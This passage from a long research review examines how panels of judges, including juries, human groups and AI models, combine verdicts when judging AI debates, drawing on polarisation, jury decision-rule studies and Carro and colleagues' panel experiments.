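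Participants endorsed these statements more than statements by human mediators, and groups were less divided at the end than at the start. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their size, but the versions revised after criticism gave the minority more than its share. In a Colorado group, the minority gets less than its share, because its few dissenters face a majority that does most of the talking.

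Agreement on a statement doesn't make it accurate, though. Tessler and colleagues say that their design deliberately set aside the substance of people's opinions and focused on combining them fairly. They measured success by participants' approval, and most of the questions had no right answer. A panel split over supersonic airliners might endorse a statement that US policy had mixed effects on the industry, which would reduce division but leave the organiser without a verdict. Tessler and colleagues also warn that optimising for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

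They also point out that using a mediator to summarise a thousand opinions creates a new scalable oversight problem, because people cannot easily check whether the summary is faithful. The problem is smaller for a panel of three or four judges, who could read one another's opinions directly. But a developer who does not trust an AI system enough to accept its answer should hesitate to let a similar system summarise the judges' reasons.

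The Habermas Machine looks for wording that people on both sides will accept, unlike Song and colleagues' five AI agents, whose agreement made people's opinions more extreme.

### A panel that has just read both sides

None of these experiments used judges of AI debates, so we can only infer what they imply for a panel. If the argument theory is right, discussion may polarise judges less than it did the groups in these experiments. Judges who have all read the same transcript have few new arguments to offer each other, and the arguments they draw on are balanced because the transcript gives both sides equal space.

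But judges do not remember everything they read, and they may remember more of the case they found convincing. Suppose the debaters make five points each, and four judges all lean towards the ban. Each judge, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of remembering each point for the ban and a 30% chance of remembering each point against it. On average, each judge remembers three points for the ban and 1.5 against. The discussion can then go in two ways.

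| | Points for the ban | Points against | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before discussion | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After everyone mentions all they remember | 4.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| After everyone mentions half of their points for the ban and a tenth of those against | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

The figures are the average number of points a judge has in mind, and the probabilities are invented. In this example, biased memory alone does not polarise the panel. If the judges report everything they remember, they fill in each other's gaps and end up with a more balanced picture than any of them had alone. They polarise when they also *speak* selectively. People tend to do this, judging by Myers and Bishop's groups, where 76% of the arguments favoured the dominant side.

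An organiser could therefore ask each judge to begin with the best points for the side she is voting against. This should help most when all the judges agree, because then nobody else will make those points.

Another remedy is to use the verdicts judges record before they meet to choose panels with both sides represented. Vinokur and Burnstein's results suggest that such panels would polarise less. But balancing a panel can make it less accurate when most judges are right. If 80% of judges choose the correct answer when judging alone, half the members of an evenly split panel start out wrong, compared with a fifth of a randomly chosen panel on average, and some of the judges who were right may change their minds.

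Balanced transcripts do not weaken the other causes of polarisation. Judges can still learn that everyone else leans the same way, and they can still repeat themselves. On a question with two possible answers, polarisation would appear mainly as higher confidence. Carro and colleagues' participants became more confident after discussion without becoming more accurate. Polarisation could explain this, but people might also have felt surer because they had spent longer on the question.

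It can be reasonable to grow more confident after meeting people who agree with you. If three judges each think the ban statement is 65% likely to be true, and each has a separate reason, combining their odds makes it 86% likely, so all three should leave the discussion more confident. If they all relied on the same sentence in the transcript, they should stay at 65%.

Confidence-weighted voting after such a discussion can make matters worse. If each judge now reports 86%, and the organiser multiplies their odds as if they were independent, the panel appears more than 99% sure. Even if the judges had separate reasons, the organiser has counted each reason three times. Weighting the votes by the confidence judges reported before they talked would avoid this.

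## Juries: how decision rules turn individual leanings into verdicts

A jury has to reach a verdict, whereas a group can polarise on an attitude scale without deciding anything. Jurors hear two opposing cases, discuss them, and combine their individual leanings into one decision under a fixed rule. Juries are therefore the closest well-studied analogue to a panel that judges AI debates. Real juries deliberate in secret, as MacCoun (1989) notes in *Experimental Research on Jury Decision-Making*, so much of the research uses mock juries, in which volunteers deliberate on a case as if it were real.

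### The first vote usually decides

*The American Jury* (Kalven and Zeisel, 1966) reported that in nine trials out of ten, the verdict was the one most jurors had favoured before they deliberated. In *Should Juries Deliberate?* (2017), the philosopher Brian Hedden warns against concluding from this that deliberation hardly matters. Perhaps nine cases in ten are easy, so that the majority would be expected to prevail, and deliberation matters a great deal in the tenth.

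The figure limits how much deliberation can improve accuracy. Suppose a panel judges 100 AI debates and discussion reverses the initial majority in ten of them. Accuracy rises by ten percentage points if all ten reversals are corrections, but by only two if six are corrections and four are new mistakes. We can't tell from Kalven and Zeisel's data how many reversals were corrections, because nobody knows for certain which defendants were guilty.

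Laboratory juries that begin with at least two thirds of their members on one side usually reach that side's verdict, according to *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004). Juries without such a majority generally acquit or fail to agree.

### The pull towards acquittal

In mock criminal trials, evenly split juries acquit about four times as often as they convict, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996). If numbers alone decided the outcome, the two verdicts would be about equally common. Jurors who favour acquittal win more often than an equally large group who favour conviction, a pattern researchers call the leniency asymmetry.

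One explanation for acquittal's advantage is the burden of proof. A juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while one arguing for conviction has to remove every such doubt. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) tested this in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, using groups of four that began evenly split. Some groups were given the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, while others only had to decide which side had the stronger evidence. Acquittal had an advantage only in the groups given the criminal standard.

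Other participants thought of arguments for both verdicts on their own instead of deliberating. Their opinions did not shift towards acquittal, so considering both sides was not enough to produce the effect. The effect seems to depend on jurors having to answer one another under a standard that favours the defendant.

Some later studies of real juries found no asymmetry, or found one that favoured conviction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argued that the way these studies coded their data could hide leniency. When they corrected for this in three of the studies, the asymmetry reappeared, though it was weaker than in mock juries. They suggest the evidence in real trials is usually more one-sided than in experiments, where researchers deliberately choose close cases.

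A judge of an AI debate normally has to say which of two answers is right, with no presumption in favour of either, so evenly split panels should show no similar pull toward one side. But a developer could create such a pull by telling judges to accept an answer only if they have no reasonable doubt about it. The debater attacking the answer would then have an advantage in the judges' discussion as well as in their vote.

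### Why damages rise

Deliberation can also make juries harsher. In a 1983 study of mock juries by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, manslaughter was the most popular verdict before deliberation, but second-degree murder was the most common final verdict.

The shift is easier to see when juries choose an amount of money. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman asked mock jurors to read summaries of civil cases and set punitive damages, which punish the defendant on top of compensating the victim. Awards were systematically higher after deliberation. In 27% of juries, the final award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand.

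The awards also became harder to predict, because juries that heard the same case differed more in their final awards than in the averages or medians of their members' original figures. Taking the median of the individual figures without discussion would have produced more consistent awards.

Hedden notes that damages may be unusually unpredictable because they have no upper limit. A panel choosing between two answers can't produce an award higher than any member wanted. But if a developer asked panels to score a debater's honesty on an open-ended scale, discussion might push the scores up in the same way. A scale with fixed ends, or the median of separate scores, would reduce the risk.

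### When a group enlarges a bias

Groups do not reliably cancel their members' prejudices, though people often hope they will. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups on the same bias, covering 15 kinds of bias. The most common result was that groups were more biased than individuals, but it was not common enough to establish a rule, and groups were less biased in some studies.

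Kerr and colleagues explain much of this inconsistency with arithmetic based on Davis's social decision schemes. Suppose something irrelevant, such as the defendant's looks, makes each juror more likely to favour conviction. The table gives the probability that a majority favours conviction without and with this bias, assuming jurors form their leanings independently.

| Individual jurors | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
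| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% → 15% | 0.7% → 6.1% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| 45% → 55% | 42.5% → 57.5% | 36.7% → 63.3% |
| 50% → 60% | 50.0% → 64.8% | 50.0% → 75.3% |
| 80% → 90% | 89.6% → 97.2% | 98.8% → 100.0% |

In every row, the bias raises the share of individuals who favour conviction by ten percentage points. If individuals were evenly divided before, the chance that a majority of 11 jurors favours conviction rises by 25 points. If 80% already favoured conviction, that chance rises by only about one point, because nearly every jury would have convicted anyway.

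Under majority rule, a group is more likely than an individual to choose the more popular option, and the effect is stronger in larger groups. Kerr and colleagues compare this with the 1992 American presidential election, in which a lead of about six percentage points among voters became a lead of 37 points in the electoral college. A bias that tips a close case therefore affects a group's verdict much more than an individual's, but the same bias has almost no effect on the group's verdict when the case is lopsided.

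This gives a different explanation for a well-known result that seemed to show deliberation removing bias. In 1978 Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller showed mock jurors a re-enacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer was obnoxious. After ten minutes of deliberation in groups of 12, this difference had disappeared.

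Kaplan and Miller thought that jurors mostly discuss evidence, which dilutes their prejudices. Kerr and colleagues point out that the evidence in these cases strongly favoured one side. With most jurors already on the same side, majority rule would shrink the effect of the lawyer's behaviour even if discussion corrected nobody's prejudice. If Kaplan and Miller are right, discussion should also help in close cases, but if majority rule explains the result, groups will be most biased in close cases, which are also where a developer has most reason to pay for a panel.

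The same arithmetic applies to the 8.6-point effect of presentation that Liu and colleagues found in AI debates. If presentation raised each judge's chance of favoring the better-presented side from 50% to 58.6%, the chance that a majority favored that side would rise to 63% with three judges and 72% with 11. This would make the verdicts less accurate only if the better-presented side was wrong.

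### Biases that change the discussion

The table assumes that a bias affects only jurors' initial leanings, but it can also affect which side wins the argument. In an experiment with four-person mock juries (MacCoun, 1990), some juries started evenly split. All four of those with an attractive defendant acquitted, but only three of the ten with an unattractive defendant did. Jurors seemed less willing to give an unattractive defendant the benefit of the doubt, although there were too few of these juries to rule out chance.

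A wrong answer can even have the advantage that a demonstrably correct one usually has. The conjunction error is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank clerk than a bank clerk. In 1990, Scott Tindale and his colleagues tested people on such problems individually and then in groups of four.

| Members right at the start | Groups tested | Groups that made the error |
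| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 37% |
| 3 | 65 | 58% |
| 2 | 166 | 69% |
| 1 | 189 | 73% |
| 0 | 131 | 90% |

When three members were right and one was wrong, the group still usually made the error. Kerr and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the standard experts use from the one group members find persuasive. When the two standards agree, as on a simple arithmetic problem, one correct member can convince the others. When the standards conflict, someone with the wrong answer can offer what sounds like the better reason. Discussion would then be the wrong remedy for an AI debate in which the false side has an intuitive argument and the true side needs a technical one.

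The way people communicate may also matter. In 1987, Timothy McGuire, Sara Kiesler and Jane Siegel gave groups of three a choice between a safe option and a gamble, framed as either gains or losses. People tend to play safe with gains and gamble with losses, even when the expected outcomes are the same. When groups met face to face, a lone member who preferred the safe option won in five of six groups if the choice was about gains, and a lone member who preferred the gamble won in six of eight if it was about losses.

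Groups that communicated through a computer network showed little sign of this pattern. Kerr and colleagues suggest that typing made it harder for members to express and recognise the shared intuition. Since Carro and colleagues' human judges also discussed debates by text, their results might not apply to panels that meet in person. Typing could weaken a misleading intuition, but also make a correct explanation harder to convey.

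### Majority rule or unanimity

Majority rule lets the larger side stop listening once it has enough votes, whereas unanimity requires it to win over every dissenter. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington found that mock juries required to be unanimous deliberated for longer, took more ballots and examined the evidence more thoroughly than juries that needed only a large majority. Jurors in the unanimous groups were also more satisfied with the deliberation and the verdict.

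More discussion does not guarantee that everyone is heard. Hastie and his colleagues also report that men spoke more than women, and that jurors of higher social status spoke more than others. Requiring unanimity also puts more pressure on a lone dissenter, because she is the only obstacle to a verdict. Asch's participants faced a unanimous group too, but they did not have to persuade it before anyone could leave.

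Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, surveyed about 3,500 jurors who had served under a unanimity rule in four large urban courts. In 38% of the juries, at least one juror would privately have reached a different overall verdict from the jury's. Hedden thinks social pressure is a plausible reason these jurors went along with the verdict, although he accepts that some may just have wanted to go home.

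The 38% is a share of juries, not of jurors. If private dissenters were spread at random among juries of 12, about 4% of jurors would be enough to produce it. The main lesson for AI developers is that a unanimous verdict does not mean everyone was convinced. Asking each judge for a private verdict after the discussion, as Carro and colleagues did, would reveal who had agreed without being convinced.

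The rule can also affect how discussion begins. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), the political economist Timothy Feddersen, drawing on his work on how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk, says that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought. This suggests that a unanimity rule alone may not get people to share what they know. It does not contradict Hastie's finding about mock juries, because those juries had been told to deliberate.

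### Voting against your own judgement

Requiring a unanimous verdict can fail to protect innocent defendants, even though it lets a single juror prevent a conviction. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this can happen if jurors consider when their votes would decide the verdict.

Suppose there are 11 jurors, and the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Each juror reads the evidence and is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The jurors do not talk, and each wants the verdict that is more likely to be correct. Conviction requires all 11 votes, and anything less means acquittal.

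1. A juror thinks the evidence points to innocence. Her vote matters only if the other ten all vote guilty, because otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does.
2. If the other ten vote as they read the evidence, then in the only case where her vote matters, ten readings point to guilt and one to innocence. The odds of guilt are about 2,000 to 1, so she should vote guilty against her own reading.
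3. If the others reason in the same way, their guilty votes are weaker evidence than she assumed, and she should not ignore her own reading entirely.
4. The model settles where jurors who think the evidence points to innocence still vote guilty 81% of the time. Ten guilty votes from people who behave like this exactly cancel her own reading, so she has no reason to prefer either vote.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
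| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, honest votes | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Unanimity, honest votes | 0.0002% | 98.0% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 20.5% | 47.8% |

When jurors vote strategically, unanimity produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than majority rule does. Under unanimity, the rate of wrongful convictions rises with jury size, from 14% with three jurors towards about 23%. This error never disappears, however large the jury, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox".

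These percentages depend on how sure jurors want to be of guilt before they convict. If they want guilt to be at least 90% likely, which is closer to the criminal standard, then by the same calculation 11 jurors under a unanimity rule would convict 0.5% of innocent defendants and acquit 86% of guilty ones.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants voted as the model predicts. Participants made a decision equivalent to a jury's in groups of three or six, under majority rule or unanimity, with or without a discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the model well, but the groups' decisions departed from its predictions. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people vote strategically more than it supports the warning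 about their verdicts.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defends the unanimity rule by accounting for mistrials and communication, both of which weaken the reasoning in the example. In many places, acquittal also has to be unanimous, and a divided jury leads to a new trial. A juror's vote then also matters when all the others favour acquittal, so the fact that it matters is no longer evidence only of guilt. If jurors honestly tell one another how they read the evidence before voting, they have nothing left to infer from imagining how the others will vote.

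Angere, Olsson and Genot's *Inquiry and Deliberation in Judicial Systems* used computer simulations of juries that deliberate and concluded that courts should avoid requiring more than a simple majority. Hastie's mock-jury experiments support unanimity because it made deliberation more thorough, though more thorough deliberation is not necessarily more accurate. Neither kind of study settles which rule gives more correct verdicts in real trials.

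A developer who accepts an AI system's answer only if every judge approves it might face the same problem. A judge with doubts could reason that her vote matters only if everyone else has approved, and so approve too. Hedden describes a reform that would avoid this in criminal trials by making the sentence depend on the number of guilty votes, so that each vote would affect the outcome whatever the others did. Similarly, a developer could train on the share of judges who chose each answer instead of on one verdict per panel. A judge would then have no strategic reason to hide her doubts.

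### Should jurors talk at all?

Hedden goes further and argues that juries should stop deliberating. Jurors could vote by secret ballot, or the court could average their estimates of the probability of guilt. They could also use the Delphi method, in which jurors revise their judgements after seeing an anonymous summary.

He argues, in part, that discussion destroys the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. He acknowledges that this does not prove silent juries are more accurate, since discussion might improve individual jurors' judgement enough to outweigh the loss of independence, but he doubts that it does. In a 2002 study of mock juries by Pritchard and Keenan, for example, deliberation improved jurors' memory of the trial only slightly, and made them more confident whether or not they were right.

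He also rejects the argument that juries must deliberate because they must be unanimous. Defenders of unanimity say that it improves deliberation, while defenders of deliberation say that juries need it to become unanimous. This is circular unless there is a separate reason for one or the other. Hastie's experiments don't provide one, because they compared two kinds of deliberating jury and included no jury that only voted.

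If jurors voted without discussion, a court could also use much larger juries, since 50 people can vote more easily than they can hold a conversation. But as with any panel whose members vote separately, adding jurors would help only where most of them were right.

Waters and Hans describe how jurors can compare their understanding of the evidence and correct each other's errors while deliberating. They also note that some juries acquit even though most members at first favoured conviction. Discussion may have prevented wrongful convictions in these cases, or the defendants may have been guilty and benefited from the leniency asymmetry. The puzzle experiments are better evidence that discussion can correct a wrong majority, because the right answers are known, but few trials depend on a question whose answer is as easy to demonstrate as a logic puzzle's.

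*Should Jurors Deliberate?* (Guha, 2017) models jurors who can judge more accurately by making an effort, which is a burden to them. Provided that the burden is not too great, deliberation improves verdicts above a certain jury size, while smaller juries do better if their members vote without it. This is almost the opposite of the practical intuition that small groups should talk and large ones should vote. However, the result comes from a model of incentives, and a panel of three people who are paid to read carefully may not behave like the model's jurors.

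The biologist Richard Dawkins has proposed a compromise in which two juries deliberate separately on the same case and the court convicts only if both find the defendant guilty. The juries would be independent of each other, like the groups in Navajas and colleagues' auditorium study, but his rule would by design make conviction harder.

Hedden's evidence is strongest against the unstructured discussion that most juries have, where some members speak first and others wait to see which way the group is going, and weaker against discussion held between two secret votes. He says that a version of the Delphi method, in which people estimate, discuss their reasons and estimate again, has worked well in many settings. Carro and colleagues' human panels followed a similar sequence, although their members did not begin by seeing a summary of the votes.

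### Where the comparison with AI debate fails

The clearest difference between juries and judges of AI debates is the burden of proof, which explains much of what juries do in close criminal cases. Legal systems accept more wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. In a debate over supersonic airliners, choosing either statement wrongly is equally bad, so a rule that makes one answer harder to reach would be a mistake.

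Jurors also have to judge witnesses in person and remember what they said, sometimes over many days. A judge of an AI debate can reread a short transcript, so pooling memories with other judges is less useful. She also doesn't see witnesses whose nervousness or confidence she could misread, though confident writing can still mislead her.

Trial lawyers question witnesses and present evidence that both sides can usually examine beforehand, while in some AI debates the judge sees only what the debaters quote. Lawyers also rarely learn why a jury rejected an argument, because juries deliberate in secret, whereas an AI developer can record every judge's reasons.

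Jurors can also do their job correctly and still reach a factually wrong verdict. Hedden suggests thinking of them as voting on whether the admissible evidence proves guilt, not on whether the defendant is guilty. But a developer using AI debate wants to know which answer is true, and a panel that correctly judges which answer a misleading transcript supports will still choose the false answer.

Real trials usually have no independent record of the truth against which to check a verdict, so the studies that Kerr and colleagues reviewed often test for bias without a right answer. They give two sets of jurors the same evidence and change only something that should not matter, such as the defendant's appearance. If the verdicts differ, at least some of the jurors were influenced by that irrelevant detail.

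The same method would work for AI debates on questions that nobody can yet answer. A developer could show half of the panels a debate in which one side writes fluently, show the other half a version with the same arguments worded plainly, and compare the shift in panel verdicts with the shift among single judges. Kerr and colleagues warn that such comparisons need many participants, because a panel of 12 people gives only one verdict. Researchers would need 3,120 people to estimate how 12-person juries turn every possible initial split into a verdict under two conditions, with ten juries for each split in each condition. With panels of three, the same design would need only 240.

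## Experiments with groups of people who oversee AI systems

Carro and colleagues seem to be the only researchers who have combined several people's verdicts on the same AI debate. Their article appeared in October 2026 and extends a paper accepted for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In other experiments, groups have made decisions with advice from an AI system, which is a similar task except that nobody argues against the advice.

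### Ten topics and five conditions

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments that most people know little about: supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion, quantum computers, civilian spaceflight, mirror molecules, lab-grown embryo models, exascale computers, images of black holes, and planets around other stars. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false, for a total of 100 questions. They prepared two versions of each debate, with the order of the arguments swapped.

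Each topic also had a pair of general statements. For supersonic aircraft, these were that people have built aircraft that can fly at or above the speed of sound, and that nobody has built one that does so reliably. Participants chose between the two statements before they saw any specific question. If more people chose one statement than the other, the researchers removed people at random from the larger group to balance them. General beliefs only roughly predicted specific ones. Before the debate, 67% of people gave the specific answer that fitted their general belief.

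The debaters also had to keep to the general statement that matched their side. The debater who denied the ban on supersonic flights therefore had to argue as if no reliable supersonic aircraft existed.

The researchers recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept 507 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person took part in one of five conditions:

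1. A single judge questions a consultant.
2. A single judge reads a debate.
3. A single judge reads a debate, then answers a different question on the same topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, the question might be whether a supersonic crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.
4. A judge reads a debate, gives a verdict, and then discusses it with other people.
5. A judge reads a debate, gives a verdict, and then discusses it with two AI models.

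None of these was a voting condition. The researchers formed the voting panels on paper afterwards, from people in conditions 2, 4 and 5.

| Condition | Verdicts scored | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, single judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
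| Debate, then discussion with people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 72 panels of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 panels of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

(The five conditions add up to 493 people, slightly fewer than the stated total of 507.)

Among the 92 single judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one after the debate and 4 switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

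The three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate had identical tasks until the debate ended, but they differed by up to 11 percentage points before it and 9 points after it. These gaps must come from chance or from who signed up, so a gap of similar size between two ways of judging would be weak evidence of a real difference between them.

Pooling the three groups gives a more reliable estimate of how reading a debate affects accuracy. Of 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. After reading it, 58 people switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement of about 10 points is smaller than the 16 points in the single-judge condition, where people had started with unusually low accuracy.

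### How much the votes added

Accuracy rose by 19.4 points under both voting rules, more than in any other condition. Most of the extra gain comes from the arithmetic of majority voting, not from debate working better on panels. The 216 people on the panels improved by 13 points as individuals (43 were corrected and 15 misled). When individual accuracy is near 50%, a majority vote of three magnifies a change in it about one and a half times, just as it magnifies a bias among jurors. A 13-point individual gain would therefore become a panel gain of about 19.5 points. The same magnification explains why the panels started so low.

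Comparing panels with individuals at the same moment is more useful. After the debate, 62.5% of panels had a correct majority, and 58.6% of the pooled individuals were right. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time produce a correct majority 62.8% of the time. The panels' result was almost identical, although the match is partly luck, because the 216 people on the panels may have been slightly better or worse judges than the full 324.

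Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of panels against single judges. Their reported tests with human judges compare accuracy before and after within each condition, except for one between conditions, which compares the two kinds of question that single judges answered after a debate. If we treat the 92 single judges and the 72 panels as separate samples, the panels' advantage of 4.9 points has a 95% interval from about −10 to +20. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 single judges and 1,600 panels to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

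The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker. After the debate, the weighted vote was right on 47 panels and the simple majority on 45, compared with 33 and 31 before it, so both rules gained 14 panels. Sorting the same people into different groups of three could easily remove a two-panel lead. The researchers could reduce this element of luck by repeating the sorting thousands of times and averaging the results.

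Confident judges were right more often. In a pool of judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 and 75.0% of those with at least 85. But only 27.6% of the judges reached 85, so a developer who kept only their verdicts would discard most of the data.

Panels differed much more depending on what their members initially believed. Carro and colleagues sorted the panels by whether most members held the true or the false general belief, and there were 36 of each kind.

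| General belief | Single judge, before → after | Majority vote, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 66.7% → 83.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 19.4% → 41.7% |

When most members began with the true belief, panels ended 13 points ahead of single judges who shared that belief, but they did no better than one person when most members began with the false belief. Debate helped the panels with a false majority a great deal, but most of them were still wrong afterwards. The samples in each cell are small, but the results fit the theory of shared errors.

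The overall figure of 62.5% therefore depends on the researchers' decision to balance the two beliefs.

### What discussion added

People in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time before anyone spoke. During the discussion, 114 of the 127 kept their verdicts, seven switched from right to wrong, and six switched from wrong to right.

This is better evidence than the comparison between panels and single judges, because each person is compared with herself a few minutes earlier. If the 13 switches were independent, the effect of discussion on accuracy probably lies between −6 and +5 points. People in one room influence one another, which could widen that range somewhat. Discussion could still help modestly, but not nearly as much as it does on logic puzzles.

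Both published significance tests measure the effect of reading a debate, so they don't show that voting works better than discussion. The improvement is significant under voting but not in the discussion groups (p = 0.118). However, the result for the discussion groups covers only the change from before the debate to after it, when their members had not yet talked to each other.

The final figures, 65.3% for weighted panels and 62.2% after discussion, are not comparable either, because the first is a percentage of panels and the second is a percentage of people. A fairer comparison would count the votes in each chat room just before and just after the discussion. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could probably make this comparison without recruiting new participants.

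Average confidence rose from 56 before the debate to 66 after it, and then to 71 after the discussion, but accuracy improved only with the first rise. Discussion may also make confidence less useful for telling which judges are more accurate. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes an experiment by Bang and colleagues in which people made visual judgments alone or with others. Their average confidence levels became more alike when they worked together, whether or not they were equally accurate. If debate judges converge in the same way, a judge with good reason to hesitate will sound about as confident as the others by the end of the discussion.

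Discussion might have changed so little because the participants could not check much. A question such as whether a laboratory in Britain has ever sustained a fusion reaction is hard to settle by reasoning alone. The participants had also just recorded a verdict, and their chats were short. No one told them who they would be talking to, so some may have suspected that the other "judges" were machines. The experiment cannot show which of these explanations are right, and longer discussions of debates with checkable quotations could have different results.

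### One person with two AI models

In the mixed condition, each person shared a chat room with two AI models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers assigned the models to opposite sides and gave each an invented demographic profile. The person saw the models' opening arguments when they entered the room. Each had three turns of at most 50 words.

The share of people who were right rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, as nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one. Chance could easily explain a change this small, and it was not detectably different from the result of talking to other people. Confidence rose again, from 71 to 76.

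A single accuracy figure combines two abilities that an overseer needs. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AI systems, separately measures how far people accept correct advice and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong. We can divide Carro and colleagues' participants in a similar way, by whether they were right or wrong when the discussion began.

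| Discussion with | Right at the start, and stayed right | Wrong at the start, and corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 73 of 80 (91%) | 6 of 47 (13%) |
| Two AI models | 51 of 57 (89%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |

Both kinds of discussion did little harm and corrected few mistakes.

This panel was unusual because the two AI models had to argue against each other, so the person in effect read a second, shorter debate. In most rooms the models still disagreed at the end, so the person would usually have had the deciding vote if the three had voted. A developer who wanted help from AI judges would more likely ask them for their own judgments.

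The AI judges' verdicts are more informative. The counts here are inferred from the published percentages, which fit 86 pairs. After reading the debate, the two models agreed in 29 pairs and were right in 28 of those. After the discussion, they again agreed in 29 but were right in only 20. Agreement between two judges who start from opposite beliefs is strong evidence if they reach it separately, but here it was much weaker evidence after they had talked. The models told to hold the false belief also reported average confidence above 84 throughout, although they were never right more than a third of the time.

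A 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, cited by Carro and colleagues, is more favourable to mixing people and AI models. In groups of 2 to 16, mixed groups were more accurate than groups made up only of people or only of AI models. This is probably because individual AI models were more accurate than people, but people's answers were more varied. Abels and Lenaerts combined the members' separate answers without a discussion, and their result does not show how mixed panels would judge an AI debate.

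### Panels made up only of AI models

Carro and colleagues could run far more panels when the judges were AI models. They used panels of three or seven judges and instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. In most panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The "diverse" panels mixed five models from three companies, and each judge had an invented demographic profile.

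On panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their verdicts during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges gave up the right answer more often than the wrong one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Requiring panels to agree reduced the share of correct verdicts from 49.0% to 44.0%. About 16 of the 386 panels did not agree and were scored as wrong, which accounts for part of the fall. Only 24 panels lost a correct majority during the discussion, so perhaps as many as two thirds of these losses were failures to agree rather than agreements on the wrong answer. This matters to developers because they can send an undecided question to other judges, while a wrong verdict goes into the training data.

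Discussion helped only when the panels were diverse. It raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% among seven diverse judges, while accuracy among seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. On the diverse panels, judges who disagreed with the majority were more likely to change their answers if they were wrong than if they were right. The judges on these panels differed in both model and demographic profile, so we don't know which of these helped. Expanding a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference under any rule.

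It is tempting to conclude that human panels also need diversity and should avoid consensus. But these judges were unlike people in ways that affect exactly those results:

- They mostly knew the answers already. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before it read a debate. A discussion may have helped the diverse panels partly by giving models a reason to stop acting out a false belief.
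- Debate moved them differently. On panels of three copies, judges with the false belief went from 10.9% right to 3.9% after the debate. People with the false belief went from 20% to 44%.
- Their confidence followed the belief they had been given. Among AI judges with the false belief, the right answers came with *less* confidence than the wrong ones. Their confidence also fell after a debate, while people's rose.
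- Copies of one model share nearly everything. Even people with the same background differ more than that in what they notice and remember.

The AI panels are good evidence about using these models as judges, but they only suggest what to test in people. A first test could record whether people judging in a chat room switch sides more often when they are in the minority than when they are in the majority, and whether minority judges switch as readily when they are right as when they are wrong.

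### Groups that receive advice from an AI system

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared individuals with groups on a different kind of oversight, in which people saw a program's prediction but were given no arguments for or against it. Participants read short profiles of real criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The prediction they saw came from COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used for this purpose.

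The experiment compared 93 people who worked alone with 92 groups. The groups discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on a prediction. The researchers aimed for three people per group, but 43 groups had only two because somebody dropped out. Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the outcomes, which gave them a chance to see that COMPAS was often wrong. They then judged six more cases and earned $0.40 for each correct prediction.

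| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with COMPAS overall | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |

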